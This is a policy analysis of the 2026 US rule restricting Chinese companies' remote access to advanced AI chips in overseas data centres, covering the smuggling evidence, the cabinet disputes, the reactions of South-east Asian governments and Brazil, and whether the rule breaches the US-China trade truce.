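In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the AI Overwatch Act that would give Congress 30 days to review a proposed chip export licence and the power to block it, much as it can with arms sales. Supporters want this because the executive can loosen the controls on its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security did so that same month in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for H200 sales to China without a vote in Congress.

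The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of confirming their location, and sellers to tell the government if they learn that a chip has been diverted. One method is to time how long a chip takes to respond to a server at a known location. Because no signal travels faster than light, the response time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Tracking would help against smuggling but would do nothing about remote access, since a chip in Malaysia can be rented to users elsewhere without being moved.

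The MATCH Act would press American allies to tighten their restrictions on selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China and on maintaining machines already there. Dutch and Japanese companies make much of this equipment, so American controls work poorly without their governments' help. The aim is to stop Chinese factories from catching up with Nvidia's suppliers.

### What the November rule requires

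The US Commerce Department acted before Congress did. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the November rule the first policy response to the scandal.

News reports have given the rule two titles. The official one, in the text prepared for the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of regulations, is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua and others used "Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology", from the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence, not a machine cleverer than people. Trump signed an executive order that replaced the older term in official language, so the bureau now writes "SI" instead of "AI".

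The bureau's main reason for the rule is that Chinese-owned companies needed a licence to buy chips but not to rent them over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had reminded exporters of the existing licence requirement in May. The bureau calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It argues that rented chips could be used to train and run models that help with weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation.

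**Remote access.** A seller now needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The same applies to Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so sellers cannot protect themselves by not asking. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

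The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H200s. Companies use many thousands of chips to train a leading model, so the rule also covers much smaller projects.

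An operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading chips over several connected sites, because the bureau counts "linked data centers" together. These are facilities that share resources and balance their workloads as one system. Counting them together makes technical sense, because chips training one model have to exchange data constantly, and poorly connected sites are of little use for that. Morrison Foerster still suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the counting method.

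The control also applies after a chip is sold. If an operator buys chips for other customers and later uses them to supply a Chinese company above the threshold, the change requires a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original export. The control covers chips inside foreign-made servers too. US export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but the bureau has removed that exemption here.

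The rule does not ban renting outright, and the bureau will review applications case by case, as it has done for H200 sales since January. The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, on the ground that it does not pose the same threat. A Chinese online retailer can therefore rent chips abroad to rank its products without a remote-access licence, but it would probably need one to train a general chatbot that helps people shop.

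Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, except companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Chips for those companies are exempt if the exporter files reports, so an American cloud company can keep building in Malaysia without a licence for each shipment. The bureau imposed the requirement because it considers the risk of diversion in the five countries higher than normal. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

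The bureau will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond by imposing import restrictions or new licence requirements, or by lowering their standing in the US export control system.

The rule also makes two smaller changes. The first affects foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. US rules treat an advanced chip as a controlled AI chip unless the foundry can show otherwise, and the bureau has given foundries fewer ways to do so when the designer comes from certain countries. This will make it harder for a Chinese company to have its own AI chip made abroad. The second change formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 but never enforced.

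The bureau filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November, the day of Trump's talks with Xi in Shenzhen. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

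The bureau issued the rule, but according to its press release the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The bureau did not explain the arrangement. It would fit with the reported disagreement between Bessent and Lutnick and with the complaints in Congress about the US Commerce Department, but the bureau may also have wanted to make clear whose idea the rule was.

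### One cluster in Malaysia, before and after

Suppose a Chinese AI company wants to train a model on 2,000 H200s, and a Malaysian-owned data centre offers to buy the chips and rent them out.

Before the rule, nobody in this chain needed the US government's permission. The bureau concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau now seems less sure that every past arrangement was lawful. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about earlier data centres that served Chinese companies.

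Under the rule, the order needs a licence because the servers are going to Malaysia. The customer is a second reason, because 2,000 H200s have a combined TPP of nearly 32 million, more than two and a half times the threshold. The seller has to ask who will use the chips, and the Malaysian company has to find out who ultimately owns its client. If the bureau refuses the licence, the Chinese company could look for a smaller cluster of, say, 500 H200s, whose combined TPP of about 8 million would be under the threshold. The Malaysian company would still need a licence to bring new chips into the country, but the remote-access requirement would not apply.

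Changing the facts a little changes the result:

| Case in Malaysia | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian company buys H200s and has no Chinese customers | No licence | Licence, because of the destination |
| A US company buys H200s and has no Chinese customers | No licence | No licence, but the exporter must report |
| A US company buys 2,000 H200s for a Chinese AI company to use | No licence | Licence, because of the customer |
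| A Malaysian company moves 2,000 H200s it already owns from a Japanese customer to a Chinese one | No licence | Licence for the change of use |
| A Malaysian company was already renting 2,000 H200s to a Chinese one | No licence | Licence needed by 17 February 2027 |
| A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary buys H200s | Licence | Licence |

The last row has not changed, and the contrast with the row above it is the bureau's best argument.

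### The evidence that chips reached China

Supporters also argue that restricted chips reach China despite the existing controls. Some of their evidence has held up in court, but some has only been reported in the press.

The strongest evidence comes from a smuggling case unrelated to Alice Huang. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to smuggle Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth. A guilty plea is much better evidence than an unnamed official's claim, though $160 million is small compared with Nvidia's sales.

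The Megaspeed case would be far bigger, but it is unproven. Warren and Coons cited the company's reported $4.8 billion of purchases and a reported Justice Department investigation into whether it diverted chips to China. Most of that money may have paid for chips that Megaspeed rented out lawfully, so the total shows only how much could have been diverted.

On 13 November Euronews reported that Megaspeed, the company linked to Alice Huang, had obtained banned Nvidia chips, which several of its foreign-language editions named as the H800. The H800 is a version with a slower data link that Nvidia made for Chinese customers after the first controls. The report suggests the chips were meant for China, because a Singapore company could have bought the better H100 without a licence and had little other reason to want an H800. But selling H800s to China was legal until the US Commerce Department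 tightened the rules in October 2023, seven months after Megaspeed took its name. Whether anyone broke the law depends on when the company got the chips and where it sent them.

Bloomberg's report of Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data centre does not by itself prove diversion, because Nvidia has lawfully sold several kinds of chip to China. It would prove diversion only if the chips were a model that no one could have legally sold there at the time. The reported purchase of H200s by Northwestern Polytechnical University would be more worrying, if true, because the university does military research.

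On 1 December members of two House committees questioned Jensen Huang behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours about his conduct and Nvidia's export practices, according to Global Times, and some lawmakers later claimed that he had acknowledged shipments of Nvidia chips to China. On 3 December he publicly told senators he believed that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He blamed bad actors in a complicated supply chain, but senators from both parties did not accept this explanation (Touchberry, 2026, *Huang faces bipartisan criticism for claiming ignorance on China chip exports*).

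Huang's testimony matters because he had strong reason to play down smuggling and had done so before, telling reporters in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. Supporters of the controls no longer have to persuade Nvidia that smuggling happens. But Huang was stating a belief, which does not establish how many chips were smuggled.

His explanation is also plausible. Nvidia sells many of its chips to companies that build servers, which they then sell to distributors or data centres, so Nvidia may never deal with the final buyer. But if Nvidia cannot see where its chips end up, the case for tracking them, or for making every seller check its buyer, is stronger.

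More evidence may follow. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas in criminal investigations of suspected smuggling, according to a Reuters report cited by Global Times, though prosecutors are treating the company as a witness, not a target. Nash (2026) noted in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that the US Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms. Rick Crawford, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, has asked Huang to testify at a classified hearing on 9 December about foreign espionage against American technology companies. As of 3 December, Lutnick was also still expected to face questions in Congress. Nvidia has announced a new board committee on national security and export compliance.

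### What would remain without the affair

Beijing calls the spy allegations a pretext for the controls. One way to test this claim is to examine how much of the American case does not depend on the allegations.

The spy allegation hardly changes the argument about remote access, because renting access to the chips was legal, as Stanciuc noted, whatever Jensen Huang did in private. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to control such renting in January 2026, nine months before the New York Times published the allegation. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the rule as overdue before it came out. The rule amends ten parts of the export regulations and was released 18 days after the allegation, so officials are unlikely to have written it from scratch in that time.

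The scandal may well explain when the rule was issued. The Information noted that the rule could help the US Commerce Department answer its critics, who had grown much louder in November. The administration had left the gap open for years, and it is hard to see why else it would have issued the rule three days before the president's talks in Shenzhen. Dille's description of the rule as a response to the scandal is therefore probably right about the timing, but wrong if it means the scandal gave officials the idea.

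The argument about smuggling also does not depend on the allegations about Alice Huang. The US Commerce Department was already investigating Megaspeed in late 2024, months before the earliest contact that officials reportedly allege between her and Chinese intelligence. If the November rule had been in force in 2024, Megaspeed's sister company in Malaysia would have needed licences for its purchases, and officials could have asked about its customers before the chips arrived. An applicant could still have lied to get a licence, but lying on the application would have been a crime.

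The Information has alleged that Jensen Huang's ties to Alice Huang over several years enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. Even if true, this would not mean that the sales were illegal or that she was a spy.

Only some of the criticism of the US Commerce Department depends on the alleged affair or spying. Warren had already criticized its record in July, when she used a legal power to demand information about its failure to enforce the chip controls, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). The complaint that Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators, and that the Megaspeed inquiry then stalled, does not depend on those allegations either. But the more serious charge in November, that officials ignored a Chinese intelligence operation, is false if there was no operation.

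Two other claims depend entirely on the allegations. Warren and Coons, citing press reports, wrote that Alice Huang may have passed important information about Nvidia's technology to China. The other claim is that Jensen Huang's advice against the controls deserves less weight because Chinese intelligence was trying to influence him. There is no public evidence for either, and the November rule would not help with them, because requiring a licence for a data centre in Malaysia does not stop anyone from passing on secrets or lobbying a president.

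The scandal supports some of the bills more than others. It doesn't support the MATCH Act, because nobody has accused Alice Huang of anything to do with chipmaking equipment. The Chip Security Act fits the Megaspeed case well, since location data from the chips would have answered many of the investigators' questions. The scandal also offers a new argument for the AI Overwatch Act, because Trump approved the H200 sales after officials had told him of the suspicion about the man lobbying for the sales, and Congress had no say. But the bill's 30-day review would have made a difference only if someone had also told Congress about the suspicion.

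## The case for holding back: officials, chip companies and the countries affected

Someone can reject everything Beijing said about the spy allegation and still think the new controls were a mistake. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly feared they would restart the trade war. Jensen Huang had argued for years that such controls mainly help Huawei. Whether or not a Chinese spy had met Huang, governments in South-east Asia and Brazil had investments at risk.

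### The split in Trump's cabinet

*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the dispute. On 5 November Lutnick met in the White House Situation Room with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Marco Rubio, who is both secretary of state and national security adviser. Bessent asked why the US Commerce Department had not restricted companies suspected of diversion, especially Megaspeed, and the others sided with him.

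The group then went to see Trump, who phoned Elon Musk. Musk also favoured the curbs. Lutnick warned that the curbs would "start a trade war with China", and the others replied that China was already doing what he feared. Trump told them to go ahead, as he reportedly had in May and August. Six days later the department still had not acted.

The details are uncertain. Caputo and Curi relied on six unnamed sources, some of whom had only been briefed on the discussions, and the officials they quote are all critical of Lutnick. A spokesperson for Lutnick's department denied that Bessent had confronted him and did not immediately comment on the rest.

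The split is well established. Bessent told CNBC on 13 November that his department, the State and Defense departments and the trade representative had wanted restrictions on Megaspeed for months, but that "Commerce has the pen", Catalini and Rugaber reported for the Associated Press in *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT*. Trump confirmed the split three days later, saying that one of his aides wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*.

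Lutnick's motive is less clear. The Washington Post also reported that he feared a trade war, but in July 2025 he had publicly given a different reason, saying he wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", while the best chips stayed in the US. He may well have believed both, but fear of a trade war is a reason to delay new controls until the talks with Xi are over, whereas the addiction argument is a reason to keep selling indefinitely.

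Most of the reported quarrel was about Megaspeed, not remote access in general. Blacklisting one suspected company is a much smaller step than requiring licences from data centres around the world, so Lutnick's worry about Beijing's reaction applies more strongly to the November rule. He appears to have lost both arguments. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, told Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman (2026), in *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*, that the wording of the rule suggested Lutnick's department had been "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line". On 23 November, the day Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, the department put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist.

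### Nvidia's argument about Huawei

Jensen Huang's argument is largely about habits and software. A company that trains its models on Nvidia chips writes code for Nvidia's tools and hires engineers who know them, so changing supplier is expensive. While Chinese companies can get Nvidia chips, they have little reason to switch. If Washington cuts them off, they have to switch, and their money goes to Huawei, which can spend it on better chips and later compete with Nvidia in other countries. The United States also loses leverage, because it cannot threaten to withhold something it has already stopped selling. Croucher (2026), in *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"*, calls this a genuine "America First" argument and not just a corporate one.

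In May 2025 Huang called the controls "a failure" and said they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from almost 95% to 50%. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said China had abundant energy and could make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

These claims partly conflict. If China can already manage by using more of its own chips, it does not depend much on Nvidia, and selling to it gives Washington little leverage. If it cannot, the controls are slowing it down, as their supporters intend. Huang could reply that China depends on Nvidia's software, which takes longer to replace than the hardware. That is reasonable, but it would still be hard for Washington to threaten a customer that can switch to its own chips.

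His argument may work better for renting than for selling. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia still uses Nvidia's software, and Washington could press the operator to cut the company off, which it cannot do with a chip already in Shanghai. Some of this business may survive, since Chinese companies can still rent capacity in data centres in the United States, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026).

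### What the figures show

Huang's claim that China can simply use more chips looks weak at the moment. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The Huawei site is one of the largest in China. Huang is right that China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

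The estimate compares two sites rather than two countries, and China could spread its chips across many smaller data centres. It also has little bearing on Huang's main claim that controls make Huawei grow faster than it otherwise would. Nvidia's falling market share fits that claim, but it would probably have fallen once Washington banned some of Nvidia's products, even if Huawei's chips had not improved.

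When Washington loosened the controls, Beijing discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips, which suggests that the controls were not the main thing pushing China towards Huawei. After Lutnick's remark about addiction, Chinese regulators pressed technology companies to stop ordering the H20, reportedly because they found his words insulting. Nvidia later told investors that Beijing had restricted purchases of H200s that the US had approved. According to Croucher, those shipments made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its last reported quarter.

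Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Waldvogel and colleagues that the more influential parts of Beijing want to wean China off Nvidia altogether. Huang's supporters could plausibly say that years of controls taught Beijing not to trust American suppliers. If so, the controls did speed up Chinese substitutes, but selling more chips now might not undo the damage.

The November rule could still cause a serious shortage. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, had forecast that the source now facing curbs would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power, according to Stan. If that is roughly right, Huawei probably cannot make up the loss quickly. Chinese companies would have less computing power for some time and a stronger reason to buy from Huawei as its output grew.

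### What the scandal did to the argument

Jensen Huang was reinstated, but his argument lost some of its influence. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said that "the political reality has changed in Washington around export controls" regardless of the reinstatement. Raw Story's *Cracks emerge in Trump's Cabinet as Nvidia CEO's return blindsides China hawks* (2026) quotes him in its summary of a Washington Post analysis. The administration kept the stricter controls that Huang's allies had spent months fighting, and Lutnick, the argument's main defender in the cabinet, came under scrutiny for his reportedly close relationship with Huang.

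Trump dialled into an Nvidia board meeting to argue for Huang's return, according to a Semafor report cited in Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. He was evidently willing to help Huang personally while his administration restricted the trade Huang had lobbied for.

The scandal doesn't affect whether the argument is true, because how much Huawei gains from the controls depends on its factories, its software and what Beijing lets Chinese companies buy. Jensen Huang could still be right about Huawei even if Chinese intelligence had hoped to use him, as US officials reportedly believe. His credibility matters only for claims that people have to take his word for, such as the fall from 95% to 50%. There was already good reason to check those numbers, because the company he ran wanted to sell to China.

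### Singapore and Malaysia

Megaspeed is based in Singapore, so the government there had a reputation to protect. On 17 November Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said Singapore would work to keep "trusted access" to AI infrastructure for legitimate businesses, according to *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026). Singapore's home affairs ministry also complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests.

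Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that Singapore did not want companies to use it to get around US controls, and he offered to help with American checks on how chips were being used. But he also said Singapore was not there to enforce other countries' export controls. A week later Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation and said that "trustworthy entities" would keep their access to American technology, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). This was encouraging for Singapore, but the licence requirement remained.

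Malaysia has more money at stake. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or RM123.5 billion, according to *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026). People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

Lenders and investors reacted before the November rule came out. Banking executives told Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, that lenders had put about half of all financing deals for new data centres on hold by 13 November. YTL Power, whose parent company is an Nvidia partner, had lost an eighth of its market value that week as investors tried to work out its exposure to Megaspeed. These early losses reflect fear of the scandal and of the expected controls, so they do not measure the rule's own cost.

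After the rule, an anonymous Shanghai-based source who had managed a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-east Asia "may not happen", though this is one person's guess. Others in the industry expected the damage to be uneven, because some Malaysian data centres mainly run social media and online shopping services.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators on 18 November to comply with the rule and said he would ask Washington to clarify how it applied to services for third parties, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also said Malaysia had received no evidence that data-centre tenants had illegally re-exported chips: "We cannot simply accuse." That lack of evidence is only limited reassurance, because although Malaysia has required permits for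 American AI chips leaving the country since July 2025, it does not require a licence to import them or make data centres disclose their users. After the US blacklisted Megaspeed, the ministry arranged for operators to be told not to serve the seven companies.

On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He described the American condition as a ban on US companies exporting chips they make in Malaysia to anywhere except the United States. The November rule instead covers advanced chips going into Malaysia and the Chinese companies that rent them there, so it remains unclear how far Malaysia would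 go along with the part of the rule that Beijing most dislikes.

### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her government was "prepared" and would look more closely at data centres because it did not want the country to become a hub for sending American goods on to China. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the likely effects (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

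Indonesia had already helped with an FBI request to trace Megaspeed's chips. Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided a Megaspeed subsidiary and found unused server racks with no graphics chips in them. That suggests nobody had installed the chips there, but it does not show where they went. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Brazil was an unusual inclusion, and The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that the rule never explains why the country is on the list. It gives a project at the port of Pecém, in the north-eastern state of Ceará, as the most likely reason. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has a data centre in Ceará, and Souza's *Data center no Brasil* cites this to explain why Washington wants to know who is using chips in Brazil. This is informed speculation rather than an explanation from the US government.

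President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government said little except that it was assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The licence requirement could affect a supercomputer that the federal government plans to buy and private data centres that Brazil encourages through its Redata incentive programme, according to Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*. Neither necessarily involves a Chinese customer.

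Data-centre operators were cautious too. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American company Digital Realty, pointed out that it was "still an interim rule". Her company has less reason to worry than its local competitors. They do not get the exemption for American companies, which gives them a reason unrelated to China to object to the rule.

None of the five governments repeated Beijing's accusation of economic coercion in these statements, though they may still have thought the rule was unfair. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, at about RM60 billion, but China and Singapore each invested about RM38 billion, and Malaysia would like to keep all three as investors.

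### The reply from supporters of controls

Supporters can admit that the controls will bring Huawei more customers. As Croucher explains, they only have to show that controls give the United States time and raise its competitors' costs, not that they will stop Chinese innovation forever. Beijing's restrictions on H200 purchases help the supporters' case by suggesting that China will build its own chips whatever Washington does. If so, selling to China would give its companies better chips while Huawei cannot make enough, but would not keep them dependent on US chips afterwards. Chilukuri warned that the administration's reluctance to close loopholes was "unwittingly helping China close the gap in AI capabilities".

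This answers Nvidia well, but it does not address Lutnick's fear of a trade war or help a Brazilian company that has no Chinese customers and now has to wait for a licence. It is strongest on remote access, where the case for holding back relies on Washington's ability to cut Chinese companies off later. By then a company may have finished training its model, which it would keep after losing access to the chips.

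## Do the new controls break the trade truce?

Nothing in the published terms of the truce forbids the November rule. Beijing says the rule contradicts what Xi and Trump agreed, but it has not cited a specific term. Its complaint makes more sense if the truce was a general promise not to escalate, and some of the language from the 2026 summits supports that reading.

The question is hard to answer partly because each government described the deal in its own words. As of November 2025, they had released no official joint text, according to Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*, though the law firm found their separate accounts generally consistent.

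### What each side suspended in 2025

Negotiators worked out the terms of the truce in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025, and Trump and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea. Chinese officials call the truce the Kuala Lumpur arrangement, while some English-language reports name it after Busan.

The only export control the US agreed to suspend in the deal was the "affiliates rule". It took effect on 29 September 2025 and extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company they owned at least 50% of. Without it, a blacklisted company's subsidiary can often buy American goods that its parent cannot. Ten days after the rule took effect, China announced sweeping new controls on rare earths and related technology. The US suspended the rule in return for China delaying those controls, according to Wiley's *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*. Porylo's *China Lays Out Details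 Of U.S. Agreement* reports the same exchange, based on the Chinese commerce ministry's account.

The main non-tariff measures that the two sides suspended were:

| Measure | First suspended until | Now suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| US measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding | 9 November 2026 | 9 January 2027 |
| China's export controls of 9 October 2025 | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027, under the general extension |
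| China's ban on dual-use exports to 16 US entities | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's restrictions on 11 other US entities | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |

Each side also lowered or suspended some tariffs. China promised general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

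In that fact sheet, China promised to stop retaliating against American chipmakers, end its investigations of companies in the US semiconductor supply chain, and let the chipmaker Nexperia resume shipments of older chips from its Chinese factories. The United States made no promises about chips, including the AI chips it had been restricting since 2022.

Although China has suspended its ban on exporting dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to the 16 US entities, Chinese exporters must still apply for a licence to sell to them, as the commerce ministry explained on 9 November 2026. Beijing considers replacing the ban with a licence requirement enough to keep its side of the deal. The November US rule also requires a licence, but it covers renting that previously needed none, so it adds a restriction, while China's suspension eased one.

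### The summits of May and September 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and set up a Board of Trade, through which the two governments discuss trade. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) limits the board to "non-sensitive goods". It does not define the phrase, but a chip that needs a licence on national security grounds can hardly count as non-sensitive. The economist Simon Evenett studied American officials' descriptions of the board just before the announcement and concluded in *The Missing Deliverable* (2026) that they were presenting it as a way to cut tariffs, unlike the trade deals of the 1980s in which governments agreed to limit exports or expand imports.

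China also promised in May to address American concerns about shortages of rare earths and other critical minerals. The fact sheet has no matching American promise on chips. It does say the presidents agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Beijing has used often since.

The Washington summit in September produced an extension of the truce from 10 November to 10 January. Bessent announced it on 23 September after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Bessent also said that China was buying enough soybeans but complained that it was falling short on other American farm goods, so the two sides were already arguing about compliance before the November rule.

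China published two lists of outcomes from the September talks. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) covers the presidents' agreements, including the extension, a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta's zoo. The commerce ministry explained ten economic outcomes, including coal, farm trade and direct flights. Neither list mentions chips or American export controls. If Xi had won a promise of restraint on chips, Beijing would have had good reason to announce it, unless the two sides had agreed to keep it private.

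In the September talks, each country also agreed to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods from the other. Some reports therefore value the deal at $30 billion, while others, including Jeyaretnam's *U.S. and China to Cut Tariffs on $60 Billion of Goods* (2026), give the combined total. The White House fact sheet quoted in Human Events' *Trump, Xi reach $30 BILLION tariff reduction deal after summit* (2026) describes the $30 billion as applying "in each direction".

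Tariffs on about 90% of the products on each side would drop to most-favoured-nation rates, the normal tariffs a country charges most of its trading partners, according to Global Times' *China, US agree tariff cuts on $30 billion worth of imports* (2026). Both governments were to begin the cuts at the same time, after each had completed its domestic procedures. The cuts cover goods such as toys, home appliances, farm products and medical devices.

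Accounts also differ on when the Board of Trade started work. The White House said the board began operating in the week of the September summit (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Chinese commerce ministry dates its inaugural meeting to 13 November (Michelle Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Both may be right, since officials had negotiated the tariff cuts under the board's name before it formally met. The US Commerce Department issued the November rule three days after the inaugural meeting.

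### A list of paused measures or a promise not to escalate

On a narrow reading, the truce only commits each government to pausing specific measures until a set date, so either may still issue new controls on anything else.

On a broad reading, the list was meant only to stop the escalation of autumn 2025, when China followed a new American control within ten days with a much larger one. A government that left the old measures suspended but issued new ones would keep to the list but restart the escalation. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) describes the truce in roughly this way, as a pause in "an escalating battle of export controls".

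The published terms favour the narrow reading. In its September explanation, the commerce ministry wrote that the Kuala Lumpur arrangement suspended *bufen*, or "part", of each side's tariff and non-tariff measures. Neither that explanation nor the White House's 2025 fact sheet contains a standstill clause, which negotiators can use to rule out new restrictions while a deal lasts.

The two governments also renewed the truce one measure at a time. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the suspension of the affiliates rule effective 9 November, a week before it issued the November rule. The Office of the US Trade Representative extended the shipping suspension and 178 tariff exemptions. China issued its own notices on tariffs, port fees and the two groups of American entities (Ma Tong, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, Global Times, 2026).

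Beijing's behaviour before November also fits the narrow reading better. When the commerce ministry objected in June to the American move against chip "loopholes", it did not accuse Washington of departing from the leaders' consensus, although the presidents had met only weeks earlier. Beijing then agreed in September to extend the truce. On 9 November Song Guoyou of Fudan University told Ma Tong that "both sides are honoring their previous trade commitments". The same article complained that Washington kept imposing and proposing restrictions on Chinese technology companies, so Song evidently did not think those restrictions broke the commitments.

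This evidence is limited because the US guidance in May mostly restated an existing requirement, whereas the November rule created a new one. Beijing may also have stayed quiet in June to protect the autumn summits.

The broad reading has some support in what the presidents endorsed. By September the two sides had expanded the agreed phrase to "strategic stability on the basis of respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The commerce ministry said the extension would give companies a "relatively stable and predictable policy environment", as translated in The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). The November controls would have made that environment less predictable for a Chinese AI company that had planned to train its next model in Malaysia.

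But these phrases are too vague to settle whether a particular rule is allowed. The commerce ministry's remark about predictability is also its own account of the extension's purpose, and Washington may not have promised predictability.

The United States weakens its case for the narrow reading by describing China's promise so broadly. The White House claimed in its 2025 fact sheet that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed export controls on critical minerals. That is a promise about results, and it goes well beyond pausing one set of rules. If Washington holds China to that promise, it cannot easily insist that the US promise on export controls covers only the affiliates rule.

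### The November rule under each reading

On the narrow reading of the truce, the November rule is allowed because the affiliates rule remains suspended. The US Commerce Department was still observing that suspension on 23 November, when it blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies by name. If the affiliates rule had been in force, blacklisting a parent company would have automatically covered any subsidiary in which it owned at least a half share.

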